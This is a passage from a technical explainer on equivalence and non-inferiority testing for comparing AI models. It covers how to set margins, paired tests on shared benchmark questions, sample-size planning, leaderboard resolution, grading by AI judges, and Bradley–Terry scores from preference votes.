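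Another approach is to set the margin below the smallest loss that users would notice. This suits products whose output users can judge themselves, such as a writing assistant. It works badly when users can't judge the output, as when a client receives wrong legal advice and may never find out. One person cannot notice a small change in reliability either. To distinguish 80% accuracy from 78% with the usual 80% power, a user would need to check about 6,500 tasks with each model. At the lower accuracy, a company that handles a million requests a month would have 20,000 more failures each month. Whether people notice a difference also depends on how the evaluator asks. In the translation study by Kim and colleagues, raters gave coherent and scrambled documents equivalent scores but could usually tell them apart side by side.

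A buyer can also derive a margin from the money saved by switching to a cheaper model. If switching saves c per task, each failure costs F, and the cheaper model fails on an extra share m of tasks, the average net saving per task is c − m × F, which is positive when m is below c/F. For example, if a company that sorts customer emails saves 1 cent per email by switching and spends 50 cents of staff time on each misrouted email, its margin is 0.01/0.50, or 2 percentage points. If each mistake cost 10 dollars, the margin would be 0.1 percentage points.

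This calculation follows Lindley's advice to weigh consequences, but it tests whether a model is worth the money, not whether it is as capable as the expensive one. Drug regulators disagree about whether other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA may accept a larger M2 for a drug shown to have an important advantage, such as better safety. The European Medicines Agency says in its draft that a company should not widen the margin because it expects such advantages. The company should demonstrate them in the trial, and regulators can then weigh them against a modest loss of benefit. For AI models, the European approach would mean testing capability against a margin set without regard to price and reporting the price alongside.

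*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) compares 24 compressed and uncompressed versions of one family of coding models, run on a laptop on the same 542 programming tasks. One compressed mid-sized model solved 90.8% as many tasks as the best model, which put it about 7 percentage points behind in accuracy, and used only 38% as much energy per solved task. A developer who quickly spots bad code might accept that gap, but energy per solved task does not include the time people spend finding the failures.

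Run-to-run variation is a poor basis for choosing a margin. Models often give different answers when asked the same question twice, which limits how precisely an evaluator can measure the gap between two models. A gap smaller than this variation can still matter to users, because the variation averages out over many tasks, while a true 2-point gap means an average of 2 more failures per 100 tasks for as long as they use the weaker model.

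Tying the margin to noise also favors small evaluations, because fewer questions produce a wider margin. Suppose an evaluator always sets the margin at two standard errors, and the models disagree on 11% of questions. The margin is 6.6 percentage points with 100 questions and 0.66 with 10,000. Two equally capable models would pass an equivalence test about 28% of the time in both cases, so collecting more data would never make it easier to show that they are equivalent.

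Drug regulation has a defensible way to use variability in setting the margin. The FDA has separate methods for drugs whose blood levels vary a great deal within the same patient, and for drugs where small changes in dose can do harm. Both scale the permitted range to how much the original drug varies when the same person takes it more than once, and both are now part of the 2026 guidance, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes two guidances for industry on establishing bioequivalence*. If patients' blood levels already have large swings, a slightly different generic may add little to them. For drugs with a narrow safe range, the limits are tighter. A similar argument applies to AI models when the claim is about individual outputs. If rerunning the same model already changes 10% of answers, a replacement that also changes 10% may be no more disruptive, provided that it is right equally often.

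### What a margin means in different units

A margin in percentage points means different things at different levels of accuracy. The table shows the effect of losing 2 points.

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors per 100 questions | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 50 to 52 | 4% |
| 80% | 78% | 20 to 22 | 10% |
| 97% | 95% | 3 to 5 | 67% |
| 99% | 97% | 1 to 3 | 200% |

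If a reference model scores 97%, a margin of 2 points counts any model scoring from 95% to 99% as equivalent, though a model at 95% makes five times as many errors as one at 99%. At a margin of 3 points, even a perfect model would count as equivalent. The difference grows when a task has many steps. If an agent must complete 20 steps and each succeeds independently, it finishes 54% of tasks at 97% reliability per step, 36% at 95% and 82% at 99%.

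An evaluator can set the margin as an odds ratio, so that it narrows in percentage points as accuracy approaches 100%. The odds of a correct answer are the share right divided by the share wrong, so going from 50% to 52% multiplies the odds by 1.08. Around 97%, the same change in odds is only about 0.23 points. If the models disagree on 3% of the questions, testing a margin that narrow takes nearly 50,000 questions. Near the top of a scale, evaluators therefore often have to choose between a margin they have enough questions to test and one narrow enough to be meaningful. This problem gets worse as a benchmark saturates.

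Leaderboards built from human votes use Elo points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which derives the probability of a win from the difference between two scores, an AI model that leads another by D points has an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

| Elo gap | Share of votes for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 35 | 55.0% |
| 100 | 64.0% |

With a 10-point Elo gap, voters would still prefer the lower-rated model 48.6% of the time. An Elo point, unlike a percentage point of accuracy, has the same meaning everywhere on the scale, but it does not measure how much voters cared. The higher-rated model's 51.4% win rate could come from trivial differences in tone, or from the other model losing one comparison in every 36 because of a serious mistake and splitting the rest evenly.

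People also describe a gap as a lag, such as one developer being "three months behind" another. The lag is the gap divided by the recent rate of progress. If the best score on a benchmark has been rising by 2 points a month, a model 2 points behind lags by one month. If progress has slowed to half a point a month, the same gap is a lag of four months. A margin in months therefore depends on the rate of progress, which evaluators have to estimate and which can change after they fix the margin. Months are useful for questions about competition between developers, but someone choosing a model to read contracts needs to know how many mistakes it makes.

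### Margins in recent studies

Five studies from 2026 show how much the choice of margin varies. Two of them compare conditions rather than models. *NOLLI* compares languages, and Kim and colleagues compare types of document.

| Study | Comparison | Margin | Chosen | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NOLLI* | The same model's accuracy on English and Korean puzzles | 10 points | Before the data | Up to about 5 |
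| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | Eight models' departure from expert answers | 5 points | Before the data | Up to 2.9 |
| Kim and colleagues | Scores for coherent and scrambled translations | 3 points out of 100 | Before the data | 0.8 |
| Patodiya | Smaller and compressed coding models against larger ones | 3 points | After the data | 0.6 in the main comparison |
| Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) | Ten programs that identify past heart attacks from survey answers | 0.005 AUROC | Before the data | Up to 0.0045 |

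One way to judge these margins is to compare them with other differences in the same study. On the whole *NOLLI* benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.3%. Few people would call that a tie, but the 6.6-point gap is well inside the 10-point margin the study uses to compare languages. A Korean user could lose as much accuracy by switching languages as by switching from the best model to the second best, and the study could still count the two languages as equivalent.

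*Response drift* used a margin of 5 points, which equals a fifth of one rating step. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to an expert's answer, and the study rescaled the ratings so that 0% is a perfect match and 100% is the worst possible. All 28 pairs among the eight models passed at 5 points, and 24 passed at 3. The 3-point check is more informative than a check at a wider margin, such as 7 points, because any pair that passes at 5 must also pass at 7.

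Patodiya chose a 3-point margin after seeing the results. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages this because nobody can be sure that the data did not influence the choice. Patodiya discloses the timing and points out that moving from the mid-sized model to the large one, with the same compression, gained at least 5.2 points, so a 3-point loss is smaller than the benefit of a larger model. But the 5.2-point figure comes from the same test results, so this comparison does not make the margin independent of the data. The verdicts would be the same for any margin in the narrow range from 2.6 to 3.1 points, but a reader who wanted parity within 2 points would reach different conclusions.

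*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, tests whether a simple, transparent program can match more complex ones. It measures accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen person who has had a heart attack a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who has not, so guessing scores 0.5. The margin of 0.005 is small, but it was wider than the gap between the best and worst of the ten programs, which was 0.0045 after the researchers removed two questions that gave away the diagnosis. The transparent program was therefore likely to pass the non-inferiority test against almost any other program, and it passed against all nine. It failed the two-sided equivalence test once, against a program that it beat by 0.0042.

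In the same study, removing one more survey question, about previous strokes, reduced each program's performance by 0.0075 to 0.0086, which is more than the 0.005 margin. The transparent program scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the most accurate rival took 1,154 seconds. A health agency might reasonably accept a loss of 0.005 for that speed, but it could not tell from the margin how many more heart attacks it would miss.

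### Reporting the smallest margin the data support

An evaluator can avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one at which the equivalence test passes. By the interval rule, this is

m* = |d| + z(1−α) × SE,

where d is the observed gap and SE its standard error. In the 1,000-question example, m* is about 2.7 points, and each reader can compare that figure with the margin they need.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) uses this method to support a claim that an ability is absent. Ferrara altered the internal computations of eight language models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.5007, almost exactly chance. With more than 11,000 pairs of runs, the smallest supported margin was 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. Ferrara writes that the method "removes the choice of δ from our hands",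 where δ is the margin.

Reporting that two models are equivalent within a given margin leaves the reader to decide whether that margin is small enough. Here the decision is easy, because a model that Ferrara had trained for the task reached an AUROC of almost 1.0, or 50 points above chance, and 0.15 points is negligible by comparison. Benchmark comparisons rarely have such a clear reference point. If a vendor reports "equivalent within 2.7 points", its customers must still work out whether 2.7 points matter to them.

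m* alone also doesn't show why it is large. Suppose two models disagree on 11% of questions. m* is 2.7 points if they tie on 400 questions, and also if A leads by 2.5 points on 56,000. In the first case the evaluator should collect more data, which will probably reduce m*, but more data would not help in the second because A really is about 2.5 points better. Publishing the observed gap and its confidence interval alongside m* lets readers distinguish the two cases.

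The 5% error rate holds only for readers who choose their margin before they see m*. It doesn't cover a reader who sees that m* is 2.7 and only then decides that a margin of 3 is close enough. The European Medicines Agency has a related concern that drawing conclusions from the observed interval amounts to testing smaller and smaller margins until one fails, which can raise the rate of false claims in a trial that also formally tests other outcomes.

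### Rules that depend on near-equality

Some AI rules already depend on whether two systems are nearly equal. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary and helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to have outside evaluators test their most advanced models for severe risks, but they can skip this for a "similarly safe or safer model". To use this exemption, a developer must compare the new model with a reference model whose risks are already considered acceptable. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.

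The benchmark condition resembles the one-sided "no more capable" claim, but the code gives no number for the margin. "Margin of error" usually means statistical uncertainty, which is larger when a benchmark has fewer questions, so a developer who read the phrase that way could qualify more easily by running a small, noisy test. The code also requires developers to allow for uncertainty with a sufficiently wide safety margin, which supports a stricter reading. Under that reading, the developer would have to show that the upper end of the confidence interval for the new model's lead is close to zero. The looser reading saves developers the cost and delay of outside testing, while the public bears the risk if the new model turns out to be more dangerous.

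In the United States, most AI medical devices reach the market after the FDA finds them "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. If the technology differs, the manufacturer has to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. The FDA has no general numerical margin for this. A 2022 law also lets manufacturers ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates, known as a predetermined change control plan. The plan sets out how the manufacturer will test each new version and what results it must achieve. An update that meets these criteria needs no new application. The manufacturer therefore has to choose its margin before it has the data, but a generous margin applies to every update under the plan, and small losses could add up from one version to the next.

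The choice of measure matters as much as the margin. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a mammography system that rates each examination from 1 to 10. Version 2.1 gave the top rating to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, and version 1.7 to 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the difference for screen-detected cancers is larger than the margin, while the difference for interval cancers is well within it. The Swedish trial used version 1.7, so a manufacturer that could call the versions equivalent could cite the trial in support of version 2.1 without running another.

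## Comparing two models on the same benchmark questions

Once an evaluator has fixed the margin, whether a parity claim passes depends on the observed gap and its standard error. Most evaluators give both models the same questions, so the standard error depends on how often the models disagree.

### Why disagreements set the standard error

In the 1,000-question example, model A scores 81% and model B 80%. The full results fit in a two-by-two table.

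| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 750 | 60 | 810 |
| A wrong | 50 | 140 | 190 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Let D be A's score minus B's score on a single question. D is 1 on the b = 60 questions that only A gets right, −1 on the c = 50 that only B gets right, and 0 on the other 890 of the n = 1,000 questions. The average of D is the observed gap, (b − c)/n, or 1 percentage point.

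The variance of D is the average of D² minus the square of the average of D. D² equals 1 wherever the models disagree, whichever of them is right, so its average is the discordance rate, (b + c)/n. That gives

Var(D) = (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² = 0.11 − 0.0001 = 0.1099.

The standard error of the gap is √(0.1099/1,000), or 1.05 points. The squared-gap term in the variance is negligible when the gap is small, so for a given number of questions, the discordance rate almost alone determines how precisely the evaluator can measure the gap.

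An evaluator who treats the two runs as independent adds the variances of the two scores. The sum is 0.81 × 0.19 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.314, which gives a standard error of 1.77 points. The 90% interval for the gap widens from (−0.7, 2.7) to (−1.9, 3.9), so a parity claim that passes at a 3-point margin now fails. The mistake is larger when the models are more alike. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, consider a typical compressed model that scores about 50% and disagrees with the original model on 10% of questions. Ignoring the pairing in that case overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

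Pairing requires that both models receive the same questions in the same form. Singh found 36 cases on a public leaderboard where the original model and its compressed copy had no questions in common for a task, which nobody could have seen from the scores alone.

### McNemar's test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the standard test for paired right-or-wrong answers in 1947. If two models are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either of them. McNemar's statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), which is 100/110, or 0.91, in the example, giving a p-value of 0.34. The p-value from an exact version of the test is the probability that 110 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 50, which is about 0.39.

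Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact version of the paired test to check whether a more efficient way of running a model has made it worse. They compressed part of the working memory and attention calculations of Llama 3.1 8B, and its accuracy across several benchmarks fell by 0.79 points. The paired test gave a p-value of 0.00002, whereas treating the runs as independent would have hidden the drop. Working back from that p-value gives a 90% interval for the loss of roughly 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the same data would also support parity within 2 points.

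McNemar's test alone cannot support a claim of parity, because its statistic does not include n, the total number of questions. In every row of the table, A alone is right on 60 questions and B alone on 50, so the statistic stays the same while the number of questions on which they agree changes.

| Questions | Observed gap, in points | McNemar p-value | 90% interval | Equivalent within 2 points? |
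|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.0 | 0.34 | −3.6 to 13.6 | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.34 | −0.7 to 2.7 | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.34 | −0.1 to 0.3 | Yes |

McNemar's test compares the number of questions that only the first model answers correctly with the number that only the second does. Whether the models are equivalent also depends on how rare such questions are, so the evaluator has to run an equivalence test that uses the paired standard error.

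Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions on which two models are unlikely to disagree. They cut the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro by almost half this way while keeping most of the informative questions. This saves money when the aim is to detect a loss. An evaluator who wants to show parity would still have to count the dropped questions in n, assuming the models agree on them. Otherwise, the gap would be a share of the remaining questions, while the margin is a share of the full benchmark.

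### How many questions parity takes

Singh calls the discordance between a compressed model and its original "churn". Across his 1,707 public comparisons, median churn was 12.0% of questions, about five times the median accuracy difference of 2.2 points.

The ratio of five partly reflects small question sets, since most of Singh's comparisons cover a single MMLU subject. Two exactly equal models that disagree on 12% of questions will typically show a gap of about 1.7 points on 200 questions and 0.2 points on 10,000, so the ratio of churn to gap would be about 7 in the first case and 50 in the second. Churn is more useful than the ratio because it determines how many questions an equivalence test needs.

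Singh used these churn rates to make a planning table for a 2-point margin. The table below gives his figure for median churn, the same figure corrected to 80% power (about 39% higher), and the corrected figure for 75th-percentile churn.

| Benchmark | Compression methods | Typical churn | Singh's figure | Corrected | Corrected, high churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Newer | 3.4% | 519 | 720 | 940 |
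| BIG-Bench Hard | Newer | 4.4% | 681 | 940 | 1,290 |
| GPQA | Newer | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 | 1,430 |
| IFEval | Newer | 5.2% | 800 | 1,110 | 1,530 |
| MMLU-Pro | Newer | 5.3% | 827 | 1,150 | 1,260 |
| MATH | Newer | 14.1% | 2,186 | 3,030 | 3,620 |
| HellaSwag | Older | 4.5% | 695 | 960 | 2,130 |
| GSM8K | Older | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 4,250 |
| ARC-Challenge | Older | 7.9% | 1,218 | 1,690 | 2,130 |
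| WinoGrande | Older | 9.2% | 1,416 | 1,960 | 4,740 |
| MMLU | Older | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 5,550 |
| All comparisons | Both | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 | 4,820 |

The correction matters most for medium-sized benchmarks. GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, has 1,319 test questions, which is enough by Singh's figure but too few by the corrected one. GPQA Diamond has only 198, and at typical churn the narrowest margin it can test with 80% power is about 4.6 points.

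Singh observes that GPQA needs far fewer questions than MMLU although it is harder, and concludes that the number needed depends on churn, not difficulty. The formula supports this, but his data do not separate the effect of the benchmark from that of the compression method. The first six benchmarks in the table total exactly 309 comparisons, the number he took from one vendor's recent models, and the other five total exactly 1,398, the number he took from a leaderboard of 2023 models. MMLU's high churn may therefore come from the cruder compression of 2023, and someone testing a well-compressed current model may need fewer than 3,000 questions. Measuring churn in a small pilot is safer than taking it from the table. At a 2-point margin, each percentage point of churn adds about 214 questions.

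Two unrelated models usually disagree much more than a model and its compressed copy. If both score 60% and the correlation between their right and wrong answers is 0.49, one is right and the other wrong on about 24% of questions. Showing that their scores are within 2 points of each other then takes about 5,200 questions.

Some sample-size calculators lead users to about half the number of questions they need for paired data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary difference test between models at 65% and 60% accuracy with a correlation of 0.3, which needs 1,028 questions. Three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala checked return 736 per model, and a user who multiplies this by 1 − 0.3, a common adjustment for pairing, gets 515.

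### What public leaderboards can resolve

Kotawala asks whether benchmarks are large enough to support the rankings that leaderboards display. He computes N*, the number of paired questions a difference test would need to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. If N is the actual number of questions, the resolution ratio is q = N/N*, and a pair of models is "resolved" if q is at least 1. In the 1,000-question example, N* is about 8,600 and q is 0.12.

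On one version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, he compared five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, for a total of 40 pairwise comparisons. Eleven were unresolved, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less. All 23 with a gap above 5 points were resolved. He then took the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, and compared each with the next one down. Four of these nine comparisons were unresolved.

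Kotawala says that q below 1 does not assert that two models are equal, and one of his examples shows why difference and equivalence need separate tests. On HellaSwag, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B differ by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. The p-value is 0.049 by McNemar's approximate test and 0.054 by the exact one, and q is about one half, so the pair is "unresolved". But the 90% interval, calculated from the approximate test, runs from about 0.1 to 0.8 points, so the two models are also equivalent within 1 point.

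The MMLU-Pro count rises to six of nine once Kotawala allows for the questions coming in 14 subjects. The formula for the standard error assumes that every question is a separate piece of evidence. If one model is strong in law and weak in chemistry, its results on two law questions are related, and a hundred more law questions tell the evaluator little about its lead in other subjects. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

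design effect = 1 + (average cluster size − 1) × ICC.

The intra-cluster correlation (ICC) measures how similar the values of D are within a subject. Each subject has about 859 questions, so even a tiny ICC matters. For the fourth and fifth models, the ICC was 0.036 and the design effect was about 31.5, making the 12,032 questions equivalent to about 380 independent ones. Resolving the 6.6-point gap between these models had seemed to require only 432 questions, but required 13,621 after the correction.

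Clustering can also invalidate a parity claim. The sixth and seventh models differ by 0.08 points, with a correlation of 0.49. If both score around 60%, the ordinary 90% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.8 points, which would support parity within 1 point. The design effect for this pair is 11.5, which multiplies the standard error by 3.4. The interval becomes −2.4 to 2.6 points, which is too wide to support parity even within 2 points.

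Fourteen subjects is a small sample for estimating an ICC, but when Kotawala resampled them, five or six of the nine pairs were unresolved in 99.9% of the resamples. The result depends more on how he groups the questions. Splitting each subject in half left five pairs unresolved, and grouping by difficulty left all nine unresolved.

### The right unit to repeat

Adding questions helps only if the claim is meant to generalise across questions. Singh's experiment with GPTQ and AWQ, two methods of compressing a model, also varied the calibration sample. This is a small sample of text that both methods run through the model to decide how to round its weights. Singh compressed four models to 4 bits with each method, using the same five calibration samples for both, and tested the compressed models on MMLU and GSM8K.

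In 5 of the 8 combinations of model and benchmark, changing the calibration sample reversed which quantization method scored higher. On MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B, AWQ scored 1.4 to 4.7 points higher than GPTQ with four of the samples and 1.8 points lower with the fifth. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the paired standard error is about 0.36 points. Two evaluators who each used one calibration sample could have reported highly significant differences in opposite directions.

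Singh used 1,000 questions from GSM8K, and many of the gaps were small enough for the choice of questions to matter as much as the calibration sample. With Qwen2.5 7B, GPTQ averaged 74.3% and AWQ 73.7%, but the two disagreed on 17.7% of the questions. At that rate of disagreement, showing that they are within 2 points of each other takes about 3,780 questions.

Someone choosing between two finished compressed models only needs to test them on enough questions, but a claim that AWQ is as good as GPTQ also requires testing several samples of calibration texts, because the next user will draw a new sample. Averaging over the five samples made the ranking more stable. In six of the eight combinations, the ranking stayed the same at least 95% of the time when both samples and questions were resampled, though Singh warns that five samples are too few to say how many are enough.

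Claims about training methods have the same structure, but repeating the experiments takes more compute. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, re-examine a comparison of two ways of training an image model, which used AUROC to measure how well the model tells familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones. The two methods scored within 0.006 of each other, but with a margin of 0.01 and two training runs per method, TOST gave a p-value of 0.33.

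That result was nearly inevitable. Knopov and Shvai calculate that two runs per method would establish parity only about 3% of the time even if the methods were identical. If τ is the standard deviation of the score from one training run to the next, the number of runs per method is

2τ² × (z(1−α) + z(1−β/2))² / m².

This is the corrected TOST formula with training runs in place of questions. With τ = 0.008 and m = 0.01, it gives 11 runs, or 12 after an adjustment for estimating τ from the data. A larger test set reduces the part of τ that comes from the choice of test images, but not the part that comes from differences between training runs.

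The figure of 12 is uncertain because τ came from only two runs of each method. The 95% interval for the required number of runs is 4 to 3,542. The paper recommends at least five runs even when the formula gives a smaller number.

An equivalence test is too easy to pass when its sample consists of repeated runs on the same questions. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested whether encouraging models to reason for longer improves their accuracy on puzzles that require tracking a sequence of exact steps. GPT-4o scored 28.3% without encouragement and 29.1% with it. They ran each condition three times on the same puzzles, with the models set to give their most likely answer. The conditions passed as equivalent under TOST, applied to the three average scores with a 5-point margin.

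The three runs differed only through small variations in how the servers carried out the computation, so counting them as separate evidence is pseudoreplication. If the servers had been perfectly consistent, all three runs would have given the same scores, the standard error would have been zero, and TOST would have passed at any margin wider than the observed gap. The same error would make A and B pass as equivalent in the 1,000-question example. If three reruns of A and B varied by about 0.2 points, a test on the run averages would give a 90% interval of about 0.7 to 1.3, well within the 2-point margin. The interval based on questions is −0.7 to 2.7, which extends beyond that margin.

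Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their runs are not independent samples and that a paired test on the 5,000 individual puzzles would be stronger, and they say readers should treat the equivalence claim as suggestive. They could not run the paired test because they had not kept records linking each puzzle's results across conditions. Their conclusion is probably still right. Even with only 2,500 puzzles and no pairing, the standard error at these scores would be about 1.3 points, small enough for a 0.8-point gap to pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin.

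### Repeated answers and noisy grading

Rerunning a model is useful because its answers vary. Kübler and colleagues note that one model can respond differently depending on the hardware, the software and the other requests processed at the same time, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Some of the disagreement between two models is therefore noise that would also appear between two runs of the same model.

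Suppose each model answers each of n questions K times. Let ω² be the variance, from question to question, of the difference between the models' chances of being right. Let s_A² and s_B² be the average variance of each model's score on a single question when it answers again. Then

SE² = (ω² + (s_A² + s_B²)/K) / n.

In the 1,000-question example, suppose that rerunning either model changes whether its answer is right on 4% of questions. Each s² is half of this, 0.02, so randomness in the two models' answers accounts for 0.04 of the total variance of 0.11. Stable differences between the models account for the other 0.07.

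| Design | Answers per model | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one answer each | 1,000 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 questions, two answers each | 2,000 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 questions, one answer each | 2,000 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 questions, unlimited answers | Unlimited | 0.84 |

In this case, doubling the number of questions reduces uncertainty more than any number of reruns. Reruns are worthwhile when the evaluator has no more questions, or when a model's answers vary so much between runs that this variation is the main source of uncertainty.

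Grading adds another source of error when answers have no simple key and an AI judge marks them. Suppose the judge marks 10% of answers wrongly, in either direction and independently for the two models. Measured discordance then rises from 11% to 25%, so an equivalence test needs more than twice as many questions. The measured gap also shrinks to 80% of its true size, and adding questions does not correct this. A true gap of 2.4 points would appear as about 1.9, so a large enough evaluation would lead to the false conclusion that the models are within 2 points of each other.

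An evaluator can correct for this by having people grade a sample of the answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a free software package that uses human labels to adjust the judge's scores and their confidence intervals. The method works poorly with very few labels, and false positives are hardest to control in small samples of around 15 items.

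A judge's errors may also be correlated. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) models judges that mark answers in batches, where a verdict can depend on the verdicts before it. On 100 new, shuffled batches, the fitted statistical model's 95% prediction intervals contained 34 of the 36 measured links between earlier and later verdicts. If a batch contains only one AI model's answers, a run of harsh marks can look like a gap between the AI models. The paper studies randomising the order and averaging over several gradings, which keeps such runs from systematically favouring either one.

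### This benchmark, or all questions like it

Every standard error so far treats the benchmark questions as a sample from a larger population. Some parity claims concern only the questions on the benchmark, and these need a different calculation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

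For accuracy on the benchmark itself, the only uncertainty comes from the randomness of the models' answers, so ω² drops out of the formula. Suppose A and B answer each of the 1,000 questions five times and still average 81% and 80%.

| Claim about | Standard error, in points | 90% interval for the gap | p, difference test | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These 1,000 questions | 0.28 | 0.5 to 1.5 | < 0.001 | Yes |
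| All questions like them | 0.88 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 0.26 | Not shown |

On these questions, A is certainly better and the gap is certainly small. For similar questions in general, the evaluator can establish neither.

NIST's researchers found the same pattern when they tested 22 leading models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual exam benchmark. Intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

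Keller and colleagues also estimated both accuracies with a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty. It produced narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but it requires more assumptions about how abilities and difficulties combine. The regression also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, the models were consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others, so an evaluator would gain most from new questions. They were less consistent on each question in the argument task, which makes repeated answers more useful there.

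A buyer normally needs generalized accuracy, since customers will ask questions that are not on the benchmark. Benchmark accuracy suits the rarer case where the test covers everything the model must do, such as every form an office processes. The choice also determines whether Kotawala's correction for subjects is appropriate. If the claim concerns MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects in their existing proportions, differences between subjects are part of what the evaluator is measuring, and the fourth model's 6.6-point lead over the fifth stands. If the claim extends to other academic subjects, 14 subjects are a small sample and the lead is unresolved.

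Calculations of generalized accuracy assume that the questions resemble a random sample from a wider population. Experts wrote GPQA's questions to be difficult rather than sampling them at random, and some models may have seen them in training. A narrow interval for "all questions like these" is therefore of little use for predicting results on a buyer's own questions, unless the buyer has reason to think the two sets are alike.

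## Comparing two models by human preference votes

Some tasks, such as writing an apology letter or planning a holiday, have no answer key, so evaluators often ask people which of two answers they prefer. The best-known project that does this is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where anyone can type a request and see answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie, or marks both as bad. Each vote is a paired comparison because both models answer the same request, and hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from influencing the vote.

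### From votes to scores

A site with 129 models has 8,256 possible pairs, and many of them receive few or no votes. The Bradley–Terry model handles this by giving each model a single score, S. The probability that A beats B is 1/(1 + 10^(−(S_A − S_B)/400)), the conversion already used for Elo margins. Under this formula, if A beats B at odds of 3 to 2 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A's odds against C must be the product, 3 to 1, even if no votes compare them directly. Software finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable.

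Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter. The analyst therefore has to fix the scale, for example by setting one model's score or the average of all scores to a chosen value.

With 129 models, this method replaces 8,256 win rates with 128 free parameters, which can lose information. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60% of the votes, and every pair gets the same number of votes. All three models then get the same score, so an equivalence test on the scores would support parity between A and B even though voters prefer A by 60 to 40. Such cycles seem to matter little on Chatbot Arena. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that a statistical model that allows for cycles predicts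 new votes hardly any better than one that doesn't.

### Testing the gap between two scores

An equivalence test on scores follows the same interval rule as one on benchmark accuracy. The standard error of the gap comes from

SE² = Var(S_A) + Var(S_B) − 2 Cov(S_A, S_B).

The covariance measures how much the errors in the two estimated scores vary together, and it depends on how the analyst fixed the scale. Suppose models A, B and D have each had 10,000 votes against model C, split evenly, and no other pairs have been compared. The table shows the results in Elo points under three ways of fixing the scale.

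| Fixed at zero | SE of A's score | Covariance of A and B | SE of the gap, ignoring covariance | SE of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 3.5 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| The average of all four | 2.9 | −3.8 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Model D | 4.9 | +12.1 | 6.9 | 4.9 |

The true standard error of the gap is 4.9 points in every row because the votes are the same. If A leads B by 3 points, the 90% interval runs from −5.1 to 11.1, so the data do not support parity within 10 points. An analyst who fixed the average and ignored the covariance would get an interval of −3.7 to 9.7 and declare parity.

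A reader who has only the published score and interval for each model cannot make this correction. With the votes, an evaluator can randomly resample them thousands of times, refit the scores each time and record the gap between the two models, which accounts for the covariance.

Even the correct formula assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the votes. Bakshi and colleagues found that the variance of results on Chatbot Arena up to August 2024 was 1.71 times what chance alone would produce. Adjusting for this would widen the standard error in the example from 4.9 to 6.4 points.

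### Testing the direct win rate

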